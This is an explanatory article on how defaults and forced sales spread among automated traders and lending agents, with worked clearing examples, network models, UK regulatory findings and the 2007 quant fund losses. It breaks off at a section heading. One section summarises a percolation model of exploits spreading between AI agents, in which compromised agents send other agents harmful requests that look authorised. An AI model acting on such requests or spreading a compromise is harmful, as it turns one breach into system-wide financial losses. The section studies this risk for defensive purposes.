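# Cascading failures among automated traders and lenders: how one agent's default spreads through a financial network

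## How losses pass from one automated borrower to others

A cascading failure in finance is a chain of losses that starts with one borrower or trader and spreads to others through links between them. For example, when one firm cannot pay its debts, its lenders lose money, and some of them then cannot pay their own debts. Bank panics spread this way long before computers. Today programs place a large share of the orders on stock and futures exchanges. On crypto markets, they also make loans and sell borrowers' collateral without a person approving each step, so a chain of losses can end before anyone has looked at it.

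Here, an *agent* is a program that makes its own decisions about borrowing, lending or trading. An *AI agent* makes them using a model that learned from data, whereas an ordinary trading program follows rules written by a person. Most of the real failures between 2007 and 2026 involved fixed-rule programs. AI agents appear mainly in experiments, and findings about one kind may not apply to the other. *Default* means failure to pay a debt in full when it is due. *Contagion* means the spread of losses or defaults from one agent to others because of a link between them.

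### A loan of 100 against collateral of 150

Suppose an agent has 50 of its own money, borrows 100, and puts the whole 150 into a crypto token. Its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, shows assets of 150 and debt of 100. The difference of 50 is its equity, what the owner would keep after selling everything and repaying the loan. Leverage is total assets divided by equity, here 3, so a 1% fall in the token's price reduces equity by 3%.

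The lender wants security, so the agent pledges the tokens as collateral: if it does not pay, the lender may sell them. A careful lender does not wait until the tokens are worth less than the loan. The contract sets a threshold, and once the debt reaches 80% of the collateral's value the lender may sell at once. With a debt of 100 that happens at 125. The forced closing of the loan is a liquidation. If the collateral is worth less than 100 before anyone acts, the part of the loan that it no longer covers is bad debt. Leaving out interest and fees, the stages look like this:

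| Value of collateral | Borrower's equity | Leverage | Debt as share of collateral | Position of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 3 | 67% | Sound |
| 125 | 25 | 5 | 80% | Liquidation starts |
| 100 | 0 | none | 100% | Collateral just covers the debt |
| 90 | −10 | none | 111% | Bad debt of 10 |

An agent's leverage rises when the price of its tokens falls, even if it borrows nothing more. If an agent holds tokens worth 150 and owes 100, its equity is 50 and its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 3. When the tokens fall to 125, its equity falls to 25 and its leverage rises to 5. To return to a leverage of 3, the agent can hold only 75 of tokens, so it must sell 50, twice its loss of 25.

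The tokens can fall a further 20% in value, from 125 to 100, before the lender loses money on the loan. If the price falls fast enough, it can drop by more than that before the liquidation goes through. The liquidation can also cause a loss, because a large sale pushes down the market price (its *price impact*). If the lender sells all the tokens at an average of 25% below 125, it collects 93.75 and is 6.25 short, even though it started the liquidation on time.

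Futures exchanges use the same arithmetic. A trader deposits 50 as *margin*, money held to cover possible losses, and takes a position worth 150. The exchange subtracts losses from the deposit and closes the position when too little remains.

On crypto markets the lender is often a *lending pool*, a program that lends many depositors' funds against collateral under published rules. It values the collateral using a data feed called an *oracle*. If the collateral for a debt of 100 trades at 95 but the oracle still shows 140, the pool does not liquidate the loan and has an unrecorded bad debt of 5. An oracle that wrongly shows 120 triggers the liquidation of a sound loan. Depositors bear any bad debt unless the pool has a reserve to cover it.

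The borrower in the bottom row of the table is insolvent, meaning its assets no longer cover its debts, but it may not have missed a payment yet. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, a review of network models, notes that researchers often treat insolvency as default. This is a fair simplification for loans from a pool, because many have no due date and instead become subject to liquidation when they cross the liquidation threshold.

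### Four channels

**Unpaid debts.** If the borrower owes 100 and the collateral sells for 90, the lender loses 10. A lender with only 8 in equity is then insolvent too, and its own creditors face losses. A clearing model traces the whole chain of losses by calculating what each member of the network can pay after others have fallen short.

How far defaults spread depends on the size of each loan relative to the lender's equity. Caccioli describes a model by Gai and Kapadia in which each lender divides its loans evenly among its borrowers and fails when their defaults cost it more than its equity. Lending to more borrowers reduces the loss from each default but creates more routes for losses to spread. The chance of a widespread cascade therefore first rises and then falls as links are added. Just before that chance reaches zero, cascades are rare but take down almost every lender.

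Yet Caccioli reports that when researchers put data from real interbank markets into models of this type, they typically found little contagion. This is a reason to doubt that unpaid debts alone explain large cascades, though they can still do harm.

**Forced sales.** A forced sale happens when an agent must sell at any price to meet a margin call, a leverage limit or withdrawals. Suppose a second agent, which has never dealt with the first, also owes 100 and holds 130 worth of the same token. If the first agent's liquidation pushes the token's price down by just under 4%, the second agent's collateral falls to 125 and its liquidation starts too. The two agents are linked because they hold the same token, though neither may know that the other holds it.

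A mild case occurred in July 2026, when shares in AI companies fell sharply. The Bank of England said investors made the fall worse by unwinding stretched positions and cutting their leverage, but that it did not spill over to core markets, according to the Straits Times article *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. This account covers investors in general, not automated ones specifically.

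**Withdrawal of funding.** A lender's difficulties can also spread to its borrowers. A lending pool with deposits of 1,000 and loans of 900 has a *utilisation* (the share of deposits lent out) of 90%, which leaves 100 for withdrawals. The first depositors to withdraw get their money, but once utilisation reaches 100%, nobody else can withdraw until borrowers repay or new deposits arrive. A depositor who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, even if every loan is good. Withdrawals made on that expectation are a *run*. A run can lead to forced sales, because borrowers who lose their funding may have to sell their assets.

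All of this can happen without computers. In early 2026, investors in several private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, asked to withdraw unusually large amounts. Some managers capped withdrawals, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

Agents that share a model or data can lose money together from a common cause, which strictly is not contagion. Suppose two agents use the same pricing model, and an error in it leads both to buy a token at twice its worth. Both lose when the price corrects, but each would have lost just as much without the other.

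A shared source of losses can still start contagion. If two agents have borrowed to buy the same asset and reach their liquidation thresholds in the same hour, their sales push the price down further than one sale would. That extra loss is contagion through forced sales. An error in a credit model that several lenders use would leave them all with bad loans at once, and with less equity to absorb the next unpaid debt. Agents that read the same alarming signal may all withdraw from the same pool and empty it. An oracle that serves many pools is also a shared source of losses.

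In a real event, a common cause is hard to distinguish from contagion because market prices reflect both the news and the sales that followed it. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since more equity or slower liquidation can limit contagion but will not stop agents from making the same mistake.

Regulators take the possibility seriously, though mostly on the basis of argument. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that if many firms rely on the same open-source components or data, they could misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and it compared this to the collective mispricing before the 2008 crisis. It also feared that AI-based traders would take increasingly similar positions and make forced sales worse when firms had to unwind them. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the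 European Systemic Risk Board, ranked model uniformity third among the features of AI that could endanger the financial system, behind difficulty of monitoring and concentration among providers.

The Bank of England also pointed to effects that could reduce these risks. Better use of data might keep leveraged firms from being caught by price moves, and investment products tailored to each client could make holdings less alike. The Bank is studying whether these effects outweigh the risks through Project Logos, which simulates markets where AI agents manage portfolios, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes.

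### Fixed rules, trial and error, and language models

A fixed-rule program follows preset rules, such as selling when the price drops by 5% or liquidating at 80%. Anyone with the code and the inputs can predict what it will do. A cascade among such programs is therefore predictable in principle, although in practice nobody may have worked out the combined effect of all their thresholds.

A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error, often in a simulated market. It receives a score for its actions, such as profit, and shifts towards those that scored well. In Q-learning, a simple version, the program estimates the score for each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every outcome. The trader's behaviour depends on the history it trained on, which may contain no crises or unusually many.

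A language-model agent uses patterns learned in training to generate a decision from a prompt that describes the market and the goal. It doesn't need a trading record of its own. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of agent with Q-learning in a simulated investment fund and found that the two withdrew their money in quite different patterns.

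Cecchetti and colleagues distinguish traditional algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from learned ones, whose output can vary. This distinction fits language models well but other learned models less well, since a trained decision tree also gives one output for each input. For predicting a cascade, it may matter more whether people can tell in advance how a program will act in conditions it has not encountered.

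Many trading systems are hybrids in any case: a learned model forecasts the price, and fixed rules turn the forecast into orders.

Unpaid debts, forced sales and withdrawals spread losses through balance sheets and contracts, so they work in much the same way for AI agents as for fixed-rule programs. If a borrower fails to repay 10, the lender is short by 10 whichever kind of program chose the loan. But past failures of fixed-rule programs are a poor guide to what will trigger these losses among AI agents, because whether agents buy the same assets or all withdraw at once depends on how they reach their decisions.

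### How much AI agents do in markets and lending

Anand and colleagues, relying on earlier work, put algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. This figure should not be read as the share of trades that AI agents decide. A year earlier, the Bank of England had asked high-frequency traders and computer-driven hedge funds what they were doing. Those that used neural networks mostly did so inside rules-based systems with a person involved. Strategies that could run with minimal human involvement were still experiments, held back by a shortage of good data and by the models' unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar markets. The two accounts are consistent if the 60–70% figure includes every algorithmic order that machine learning contributed to in any way.

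AI was less advanced in lending. The Bank of England judged in 2025 that its use in credit risk management was at an early stage overall, though some lenders used established methods such as decision trees to screen applicants and set prices. Crypto lending pools are far more automated than any bank, but they run on fixed rules.

In a record published in April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, said it saw little evidence that the system had adopted advanced AI (complex deep learning, generative AI and AI agents) in a way that would present systemic risk. It also saw little evidence that such AI was making core decisions in credit, insurance underwriting, trading or investment. One key reason was that firms themselves thought systems so hard to interpret and predict carried more risk than benefit in important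 uses. The committee expected systemic risk to grow, perhaps quickly, once better technology changed firms' view.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in this way. The committee's wording, that there was little evidence that they had, is slightly weaker but safer, because trading models are private and a supervisor sees only part of what firms run.

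A survey that the Bank carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, added numbers in October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. The detailed results come from 105 firms that answered in full, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe the participants and not the whole sector. Business Quarter gives the breakdown by how much freedom the agents had:

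| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and 2% of 105 is about two firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. It also reports that the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54% of the provider relationships firms listed. This is some evidence of shared dependence, but weak evidence that traders will act alike, because the trading firms the Bank spoke to in 2025 tended to build their models in-house.

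Business Quarter reports that, as of November 2026, the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, but called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The proposals include circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, and kill switches for individual algorithms.

The survey covers firms that the Bank and the FCA regulate. It leaves out many of the traders on offshore crypto exchanges and the people who set up lending pools. Automated liquidation has gone furthest in those markets, and a low figure for AI agents in British banks is little guide to how many are trading there.

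## A default traced through a network of four lending agents

Losses from unpaid debts are the easiest kind of contagion to calculate, because every contract fixes how much one agent owes another. In the standard method, from *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) assume that all the firms in a network settle their debts at once through a single clearing mechanism, and calculate what each can pay given what the others pay.

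The model follows the usual rules of debt. An agent pays its creditors before its owner keeps anything, and the owner does not have to add money from elsewhere. If the agent cannot pay in full, it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share that in proportion to what it owes them. In symbols:

p_i = min(owed_i, e_i + sum over j of share_ji × p_j)

Here p_i is the total that agent i pays, owed_i is its total debt, and e_i is its outside assets, meaning everything it owns except loans to other agents in the network. share_ji is the fraction of agent j's debt that j owes to i. Each agent pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is smaller.

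How much money an agent has depends on what its borrowers pay, and if the debts run in a loop, those payments can depend on what the agent itself pays. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies all the equations.

### A strategy that loses 60

Take four agents that have lent to each other without collateral, with every debt due today:

| Agent | Outside assets | Due from other agents | Owes | Equity |
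|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 60 to B, 40 to C | 10 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 70 to C | 10 |
| C | 10 | 110 | 100 to D | 20 |
| D | 35 | 100 | 110 to outsiders | 25 |

A's trading strategy now loses 60, leaving A with outside assets of 50. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm first assumes that every agent pays in full, then finds any that cannot, reduces their payments and repeats the check.

1. If everyone else pays in full, A has 50 and owes 100, so it defaults. B would have 80 against debts of 70, C would have 120 against 100, and D would have 135 against 110.
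2. A pays 50, of which 30 goes to B and 20 to C. B now has 50 and owes 70, so it defaults. C has exactly 100 if B pays in full, just enough to cover its debt.
3. B pays C 50. C has 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 and owes 100, so it defaults too.
4. C pays D 80. D has 115 and owes 110, so it pays in full and keeps equity of 5. There are no new defaults, and the calculation ends.

The four agents lose 10, 10, 20 and 20 of equity, which equals A's original loss of 60. The unpaid debts total 90 because the same loss passes through several contracts before reaching D, which loses 20 even though it has never dealt with A.

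A calculation that counted only lenders' direct losses from A's default would have missed C's default. A's default costs C 20, which equals its equity, so C can still pay its debts. B's default then costs C another 20, which it cannot cover.

Every round either adds a defaulter or ends the calculation, so a network of n agents requires at most n rounds. When defaulters owe each other money, each round also involves solving a set of simultaneous equations, which a computer does quickly. Getting the data is harder, because the calculation requires every debt in the network, while B knows only its own contracts and cannot tell that C is about to fail. Collateral would also change the calculation, since a secured lender sells the collateral first and shares in the other assets only for what it is still owed.

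The equations can also have more than one solution. Suppose two agents have no outside assets and each owes the other 10. The equations hold whether both pay 10, both pay 4, or neither pays anything. Eisenberg and Noe ruled this out with the mild condition that following the debts from any agent must lead to at least one agent with outside assets. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (2022) replaces this condition with the convention that payments do not start where there is no outside money, and proves that every such system then has exactly one solution.

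### What bankruptcy costs add

In the example, no more value is lost after A's original loss, and the clearing calculation only determines who bears that loss. Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, added a cost of default to the model, which a failing bank incurs when it has to call in its loans. For an automated lender, these further losses might come from legal fees, a long delay, or a poor price in a forced sale.

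Suppose each defaulter loses 10% of its assets before its creditors receive anything. A has 50, loses 5 and pays 45, with 27 going to B and 18 to C. B then has 47 and pays 42.3. C has 70.3 and pays about 63.3. D then has 98.3 but owes 110, so it fails too.

| Agent | Owes | Pays without bankruptcy costs | Pays if each default destroys 10% of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 42.3 |
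| C | 100 | 80 | 63.3 |
| D | 110 | 110 | 88.4 |

The four defaults together destroy 26.6, so the total loss rises from 60 to 86.6. The agents lose all 65 of their equity, and outsiders, who lost nothing before, lose 21.6.

D fails if each default destroys more than about 2.8% of the defaulter's assets, well below the 10% assumed here. With the cost at 10%, D fails if A loses about 45, whereas without bankruptcy costs A would have to lose more than 65, the combined equity of all four agents. Bankruptcy costs also make total losses jump when A defaults. If A loses exactly 10, it can still pay everyone, but if it loses slightly more, it defaults and bankruptcy costs destroy another 10.

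The costs of bankruptcy are hard to estimate in practice. By some estimates, creditors recover less than 60% of what they are owed, and even less in a crisis, but the shortfall includes losses from before the bankruptcy as well as the costs of the bankruptcy itself.

Rogers and Veraart found that, with default costs, many different sets of payments can satisfy the equations, even among agents that have outside assets. Suppose two agents have outside assets of 5 each, and each owes the other 100. If both pay in full, each has 105 and can pay the 100 it owes. But if both default and pay only 45, each has 50, loses 10% of that to default costs and can pay only 45. This outcome also satisfies the equations, although both agents would be solvent if each received full payment from the other.

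The round-by-round method, which starts by assuming full payment, finds the solution with the highest payments, but real agents may not reach it. Csóka and Herings (2018) showed that most decentralised ways of settling debts, in which agents pay without a central calculation, lead to the solution with the lowest payments. This is a particular risk when lending programs each wait for money to arrive before sending any. A clearing house would avoid both defaults by netting the two debts of 100 against each other.

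Default costs also give other agents a reason to rescue a failing one, a possibility that Rogers and Veraart study. A needs another 50 to pay its debts in full. Without default costs, B, C and D together lose 50 if A fails, so they gain nothing by rescuing it. With default costs of 10%, they lose 55, so a joint rescue leaves them 5 better off. But B and C have only 30 of equity between them, so the rescue works only if D contributes. D has no contract with A and may not know that it is at risk. Fixed-rule programs will not organise such a rescue unless somebody has already written a rule for it.

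The example is also deliberately a bad case. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2014) derives limits on network losses from each firm's size, its leverage, and the fraction of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. Spillovers do the most harm when firms differ in size and the first to fail has high leverage and owes much of its debt inside the network. A has leverage of 11 and owes all its debt to other agents. D's failure doesn't spread losses to other agents because D owes only outsiders.

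Glasserman and Young call contagion "weak" if a group of firms is no more likely to fail through it than through separate shocks that hit each firm directly. They estimated that expected losses from network effects were small unless banks differed substantially in size, among other conditions. They also considered bankruptcy costs and falls in the market value of loans as mechanisms that can make a shock much larger.

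### More links, or fewer

A lender can also protect itself by spreading its loans over more borrowers. Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, argued that a densely connected network is safer because more creditors share a failing bank's losses. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that this holds only for shocks below a certain size, and that the same links spread the damage from larger ones.

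Four equal agents are enough to see why. Each has outside assets of 50 and owes outsiders 40, which it pays first. Each has also lent 60 to the other agents and borrowed 60 from them, so its equity is 10. In the dense network every agent lends 20 to each of the other three. In the sparse one they form two separate pairs, and each lends 60 to its partner. One agent then loses some of its outside assets, and there are no bankruptcy costs:

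| Loss at one agent | Dense network | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 agent fails, outsiders lose nothing | 2 agents fail, outsiders lose 5 |
| 50 | 4 agents fail, outsiders lose 10 | 2 agents fail, outsiders lose 30 |

After a loss of 25, the failing agent's own equity absorbs 10, and the other 15 falls on its lenders. In the dense network, each of the three lenders loses 5, which its equity of 10 can absorb. In a pair, the only lender loses all 15, which is more than its equity of 10, so it fails too.

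The dense network limits the damage to one failure until the loss exceeds 40, the combined equity of all four agents. Above 40, all four fail. In the pairs, the partner of the first agent to fail also fails once the loss exceeds 20, but the other pair survives however large the loss.

Separating the agents can leave outside creditors worse off. At a loss of 50, the failing pair's outside creditors lose 30 instead of 10, because only two agents' equity absorbs the loss. If those creditors are ordinary depositors, it might be better for all four agents to fail.

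Gai and Kapadia (2008) studied large random networks in *Contagion in Financial Networks*. The rise and fall in cascade risk that they found depends on whether a single loan exceeds the lender's equity. Suppose every agent has equity of 4 and has lent 20 in total, in equal amounts. An agent with four borrowers has lent 5 to each, so one default brings it down. With five borrowers, each loan is 4, and the agent survives one default but has no equity left. An agent that one default can bring down is *vulnerable*, and a first default can start a large cascade only if enough vulnerable agents are linked to one another.

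When a borrower fails and its lenders recover nothing, as the model assumes, a lender fails with it if it has at most three other borrowers. Multiplying the probability of that by the average number of lenders gives the number of further defaults that each early default causes. In a random network with these balance sheets the figures are:

| Average number of borrowers per agent | Chance that a borrower's default brings down its lender | Further defaults per default |
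|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.34 |

A cascade from a single default can grow only if the last column exceeds 1. Here it does when the average number of borrowers is between just over 1 and about 5.8. Below that range, most agents would fail after one default, but the network consists of small disconnected groups. Above it, most lenders can survive a single default.

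The rare cascades near the top of the range do so much damage because each agent has nearly six borrowers, and many lenders suffer a second and third default, so spreading their loans no longer protects them. Gai and Kapadia call this tendency "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that having survived large shocks is unlikely to be a reliable guide to future contagion. A network could absorb a dozen failures and then collapse after another of similar size because that one hit a different agent.

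That calculation holds fixed the total amount each agent lends. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) also varies that total. In its model, firms own parts of each other, and a firm whose value falls below a threshold suffers a further sudden loss, much like a bankruptcy cost. The paper uses *integration* to mean the fraction of a firm that other firms in the network own, and *diversification* to mean how widely that fraction is spread among them.

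More integration makes first failures rarer, since each firm depends less on its own assets, but once a first failure occurs, more firms fail because of their links. More diversification increases the number of failures up to a point and then reduces it. Networks were most fragile with medium levels of both, so a partial move towards diversification can leave everyone worse off.

### Real interbank networks

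Most studies that found little contagion in real interbank markets used Furfine's algorithm. It removes one bank, makes its creditors write off their loans to it, removes any bank whose losses exceed its equity, and repeats until no more banks fail.

In its basic form, the algorithm is harsher than Eisenberg and Noe's model because it assumes that creditors recover nothing. Under that assumption, A, B, C and D would all fail even without bankruptcy costs, because D would lose all of the 100 it lent to C. Simulations that made the same assumption still found few further failures, which is fairly strong evidence that direct loans between banks rarely cause a large cascade by themselves.

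However, the finding depends on the loans being small relative to the lender's equity. In the four-agent example, every loan is at least twice the lender's equity, and B's loan to A is six times B's equity. An automated lender that puts most of its funds with one borrower looks more like B than like a bank in those simulations. Much of the evidence also comes from banks within a single country, since regulators collect the data nationally.

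Real networks also differ from random ones in that a few banks have very many links and most have few. Simulations that Caccioli reviews suggest that such networks withstand shocks better than random ones when a randomly chosen bank fails, but worse when their most connected banks fail. An average over all possible first failures can therefore hide the few that do the most damage.

Another objection is that Furfine's algorithm leaves out losses that occur before anyone defaults. It keeps a loan at full value until the borrower fails, although in practice lenders mark down loans to a borrower in trouble. In an alternative called DebtRank, lenders write down their loans in proportion to the borrower's loss of equity, so if a borrower loses 10% of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by 10%.

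Suppose A loses 1, a tenth of its equity. In the clearing model, A still pays everyone, so nobody else loses anything. Under DebtRank, B writes down its loan of 60 by 6 and so loses 60% of its own equity. C writes down its loan to A by 4 and its loan to B by 42, together more than its equity of 20. D then loses all of its equity too, which brings the total loss to 52.

DebtRank surely overstates the losses in this network, because A still has 9 of equity and can repay in full. Caccioli describes a more plausible later version that reacts less to small losses. But an agent that values its loans at market prices could suffer some of the losses DebtRank predicts, and a program that sells or withdraws at a set threshold could then act on them before any borrower misses a payment.

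Under DebtRank, diversification can also destabilize a network. Caccioli describes work by Bardoscia and colleagues, who started with a sparse network in which no chain of loans led back to where it began. They added loans at random while keeping each bank's total interbank lending and borrowing the same. On average the network became less stable, which they attributed to particular loops that the new loans created. Losses can grow each time they go round a loop if the loans in it are large relative to the banks' equity.

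The objection with the best empirical support is that the simulations leave out other ways losses spread. Caccioli and colleagues tested the Austrian interbank network with unpaid debts alone, with falling prices of shared assets alone, and with both together. When the banks' other assets were similar enough, the combination could make the system unstable even if neither channel alone caused a large cascade. Using Mexican data, Poledna and colleagues found that ignoring this interaction led to significant underestimates of losses.

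Studies of banking systems together suggest that shared assets cause more contagion than interbank loans do. The loans still matter because losses on them weaken lenders just as the prices of the lenders' assets are falling.

### Dependencies among AI agents

AI agents can depend on each other without lending any money, for example by using the same tools, reading each other's output or carrying out each other's requests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, applies a percolation model to these links. Percolation theory describes when random connections join up into one large cluster, and Gai and Kapadia's result rests on the same idea. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents spread a compromise, such as an exploit that makes an agent behave harmfully, rather than an unpaid debt.

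Each agent has c links on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. Their product, β = cq, is the average number of agents to which a compromised agent passes the fault. If β is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only a handful of others, however many agents there are. Above 1 it can reach a fraction S of them all, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An agent has on average β links that would transmit the fault, and a fraction S of the agents at the other end are compromised, so the chance that it escapes the fault is e^(−βS). Setting this equal to 1 − S, the fraction of agents that escape, gives an outbreak of about 31% of agents for β = 1.2 and about 80% for β = 2. S is also the chance that a random first compromise starts the large outbreak.

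Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With β = 2, splitting them into four equal groups reduces the largest outbreak from 80% of all agents to 20%. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this protection works only if the outbreak has a single starting point. An attacker who compromises one agent in every group can still cause the full outbreak.

Nagaraj and Lee then add persuasion, in which a compromised agent sends another a harmful request that looks authorised. Suppose the technical links give a β of 0.8, below the threshold of 1, and persuasion adds 0.4. The total is 1.2, so a large outbreak is possible. Removing either kind of link would prevent it. But if persuasion alone contributed more than 1, a large outbreak could spread through messages no matter how well the agents' software was isolated.

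Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to act by another agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the relevant figure is 0.8, the larger of 0.8 and 0.4, and the outbreak stays small. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. They think the stronger assumption usually holds where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read, but they have no data on it.

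The threshold and the formula for S follow mathematically from the assumptions, and Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of 4,000 agents agree closely with them. The simulations check the mathematics but do not test whether real AI agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee assume that links are random, that each transmits independently and that one probability applies to all of them. They describe their numbers as illustrative and call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

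Random links are a questionable assumption for finance, where a few firms have most of the connections. The lack of any buffer in Nagaraj and Lee's model matters more. In Gai and Kapadia's model, a lender with more borrowers makes smaller loans, so its equity may absorb a default. In Nagaraj and Lee's, each additional link is another way for a failure to reach an agent, so adding links at the same q always increases the risk. Which model is more accurate depends on whether an agent checks what it receives from several sources or acts on any one of them.

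There is also little evidence on persuasion. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models made investment decisions. When the researchers reversed the colours that marked good and bad news but left the probabilities unchanged, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors. This result is a good reason to think that presentation can mislead such agents, but the experiment did not measure how often one agent would obey a harmful request from another.

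Nagaraj and Lee treat a fault in a shared model separately because every agent has it from the start. In their example, each agent suffers independent losses that average 0.15, and a shared fault has a 3% chance of costing every agent 1. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases settles at 0.75. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15.

A compromised agent does not necessarily default, either. To calculate how financial losses from an outbreak would spread, we would need to know how much each affected agent loses, how much equity it has and whom it owes. Those losses could then replace A's single loss of 60 in the clearing calculation, with several agents already short of money at the start of the first round.

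## August 2007: quantitative equity funds forced to sell the same shares

Losses can also pass between agents that have no contract with each other. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. These funds had bet on many of the same shares, but they owed each other nothing, so a clearing calculation would have shown no link between them.

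A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow money and sell short. Selling a share short means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. The funds in trouble were mostly *quantitative market-neutral* funds. They used computer models to rank hundreds or thousands of shares, then bought the highest-ranked and sold short an equal value of the lowest-ranked. Gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market therefore roughly cancelled out.

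The funds' models were closer to fixed-rule programs than to AI agents, and people still decided how much the funds borrowed and when to cut back.

### Heavy losses in a quiet market

Hedge funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and used its losses as a sign of what was happening to the real funds. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The amount it puts into share i is

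w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where R_i is the share's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return of all the shares and N is their number. If the average is zero, a share that fell 3% gets a purchase three times as large as one that fell 1%.

The strategy makes money when price moves partly reverse the next day, as they usually did, and loses money when they continue. A large liquidation that takes several days makes them continue, because the seller keeps pushing down the same shares. Losses on this strategy can therefore reveal a liquidation that nobody has announced. Khandani and Lo applied it to about 3,700 US shares, with these results for the week:

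| Day | S&P 500 share index | Strategy | Strategy at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage here counts purchases and short sales together, so at 8:1 a fund with equity of 100 buys shares worth 400 and sells short another 400. The third column assumes 2:1. Khandani and Lo estimated the 8:1 figure from the strategy's falling profits, without observing the funds' borrowing. As more money flowed into such funds, the strategy's average daily return dropped from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so by 2006 a fund needed almost 8:1 to earn what it would have earned at 2:1 in 1998.

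The simulation ignores trading costs, which makes its profits in normal times unrealistically high but matters less when comparing one week with another. The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations by 2006 standards, which should almost never happen if returns follow a normal distribution. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. The funds' risk estimates were probably wrong, because they were based on a period without such a liquidation.

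At 8:1 leverage, a fund that started Tuesday with 100 would have had about 75 left on Thursday evening. Friday's rebound would have brought it back to about 93 if it had kept all its positions, but only to about 84 if it had halved them on Thursday night.

People had time to intervene because the market closed each afternoon. Managers could study Tuesday's and Wednesday's losses before trading began on Thursday. Khandani and Lo think most of the affected funds had cut their positions by then, either by choice or because they had exceeded their lenders' limits. But a manager could not see how many others were doing the same. Crypto futures exchanges, where liquidation is automatic, have no overnight pause.

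### The unwind hypothesis

According to Khandani and Lo's *unwind hypothesis*, the selling began because of losses outside the share market. In July 2007, many investors lost money on US subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers). A fund or bank trading desk that held both mortgage investments and shares may then have needed cash, perhaps for a margin call, and sold a market-neutral portfolio of shares because it was the easiest to sell.

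To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it has bought and buys back those it has sold short. The selling lowers the price of the first group and the buying raises the price of the second, so any fund with similar positions loses on both. In August 2007, some of those funds reached their own limits and had to close positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction.

Many funds had similar positions because they used models to find the same well-known patterns in the same historical data. Many also used risk software from the same few suppliers.

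Even a fund with a good model could lose money this way. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. The numbers are unrelated to the companies' value, but if one large fund closes its positions quickly, every other fund using the strategy loses money.

The pattern of losses across companies of different sizes fits the hypothesis. Khandani and Lo divided the shares into ten groups by company size and ran the strategy on each. From Tuesday to Thursday, it gained 2.5% on the smallest companies, lost 9.3% on the fourth-smallest group and lost 3.5% on the largest companies. Quantitative funds had most reason to trade in the middle groups, since shares in the smallest companies were hard to trade in volume and shares in the largest offered little profit.

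Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that traded mainly bonds. The turmoil had little or no effect on the strategy's profits that month. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 such strategies had attracted more money and used more leverage, and that more firms traded both bonds and shares, so losses on one could force them to sell the other.

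### The arithmetic of forced sales

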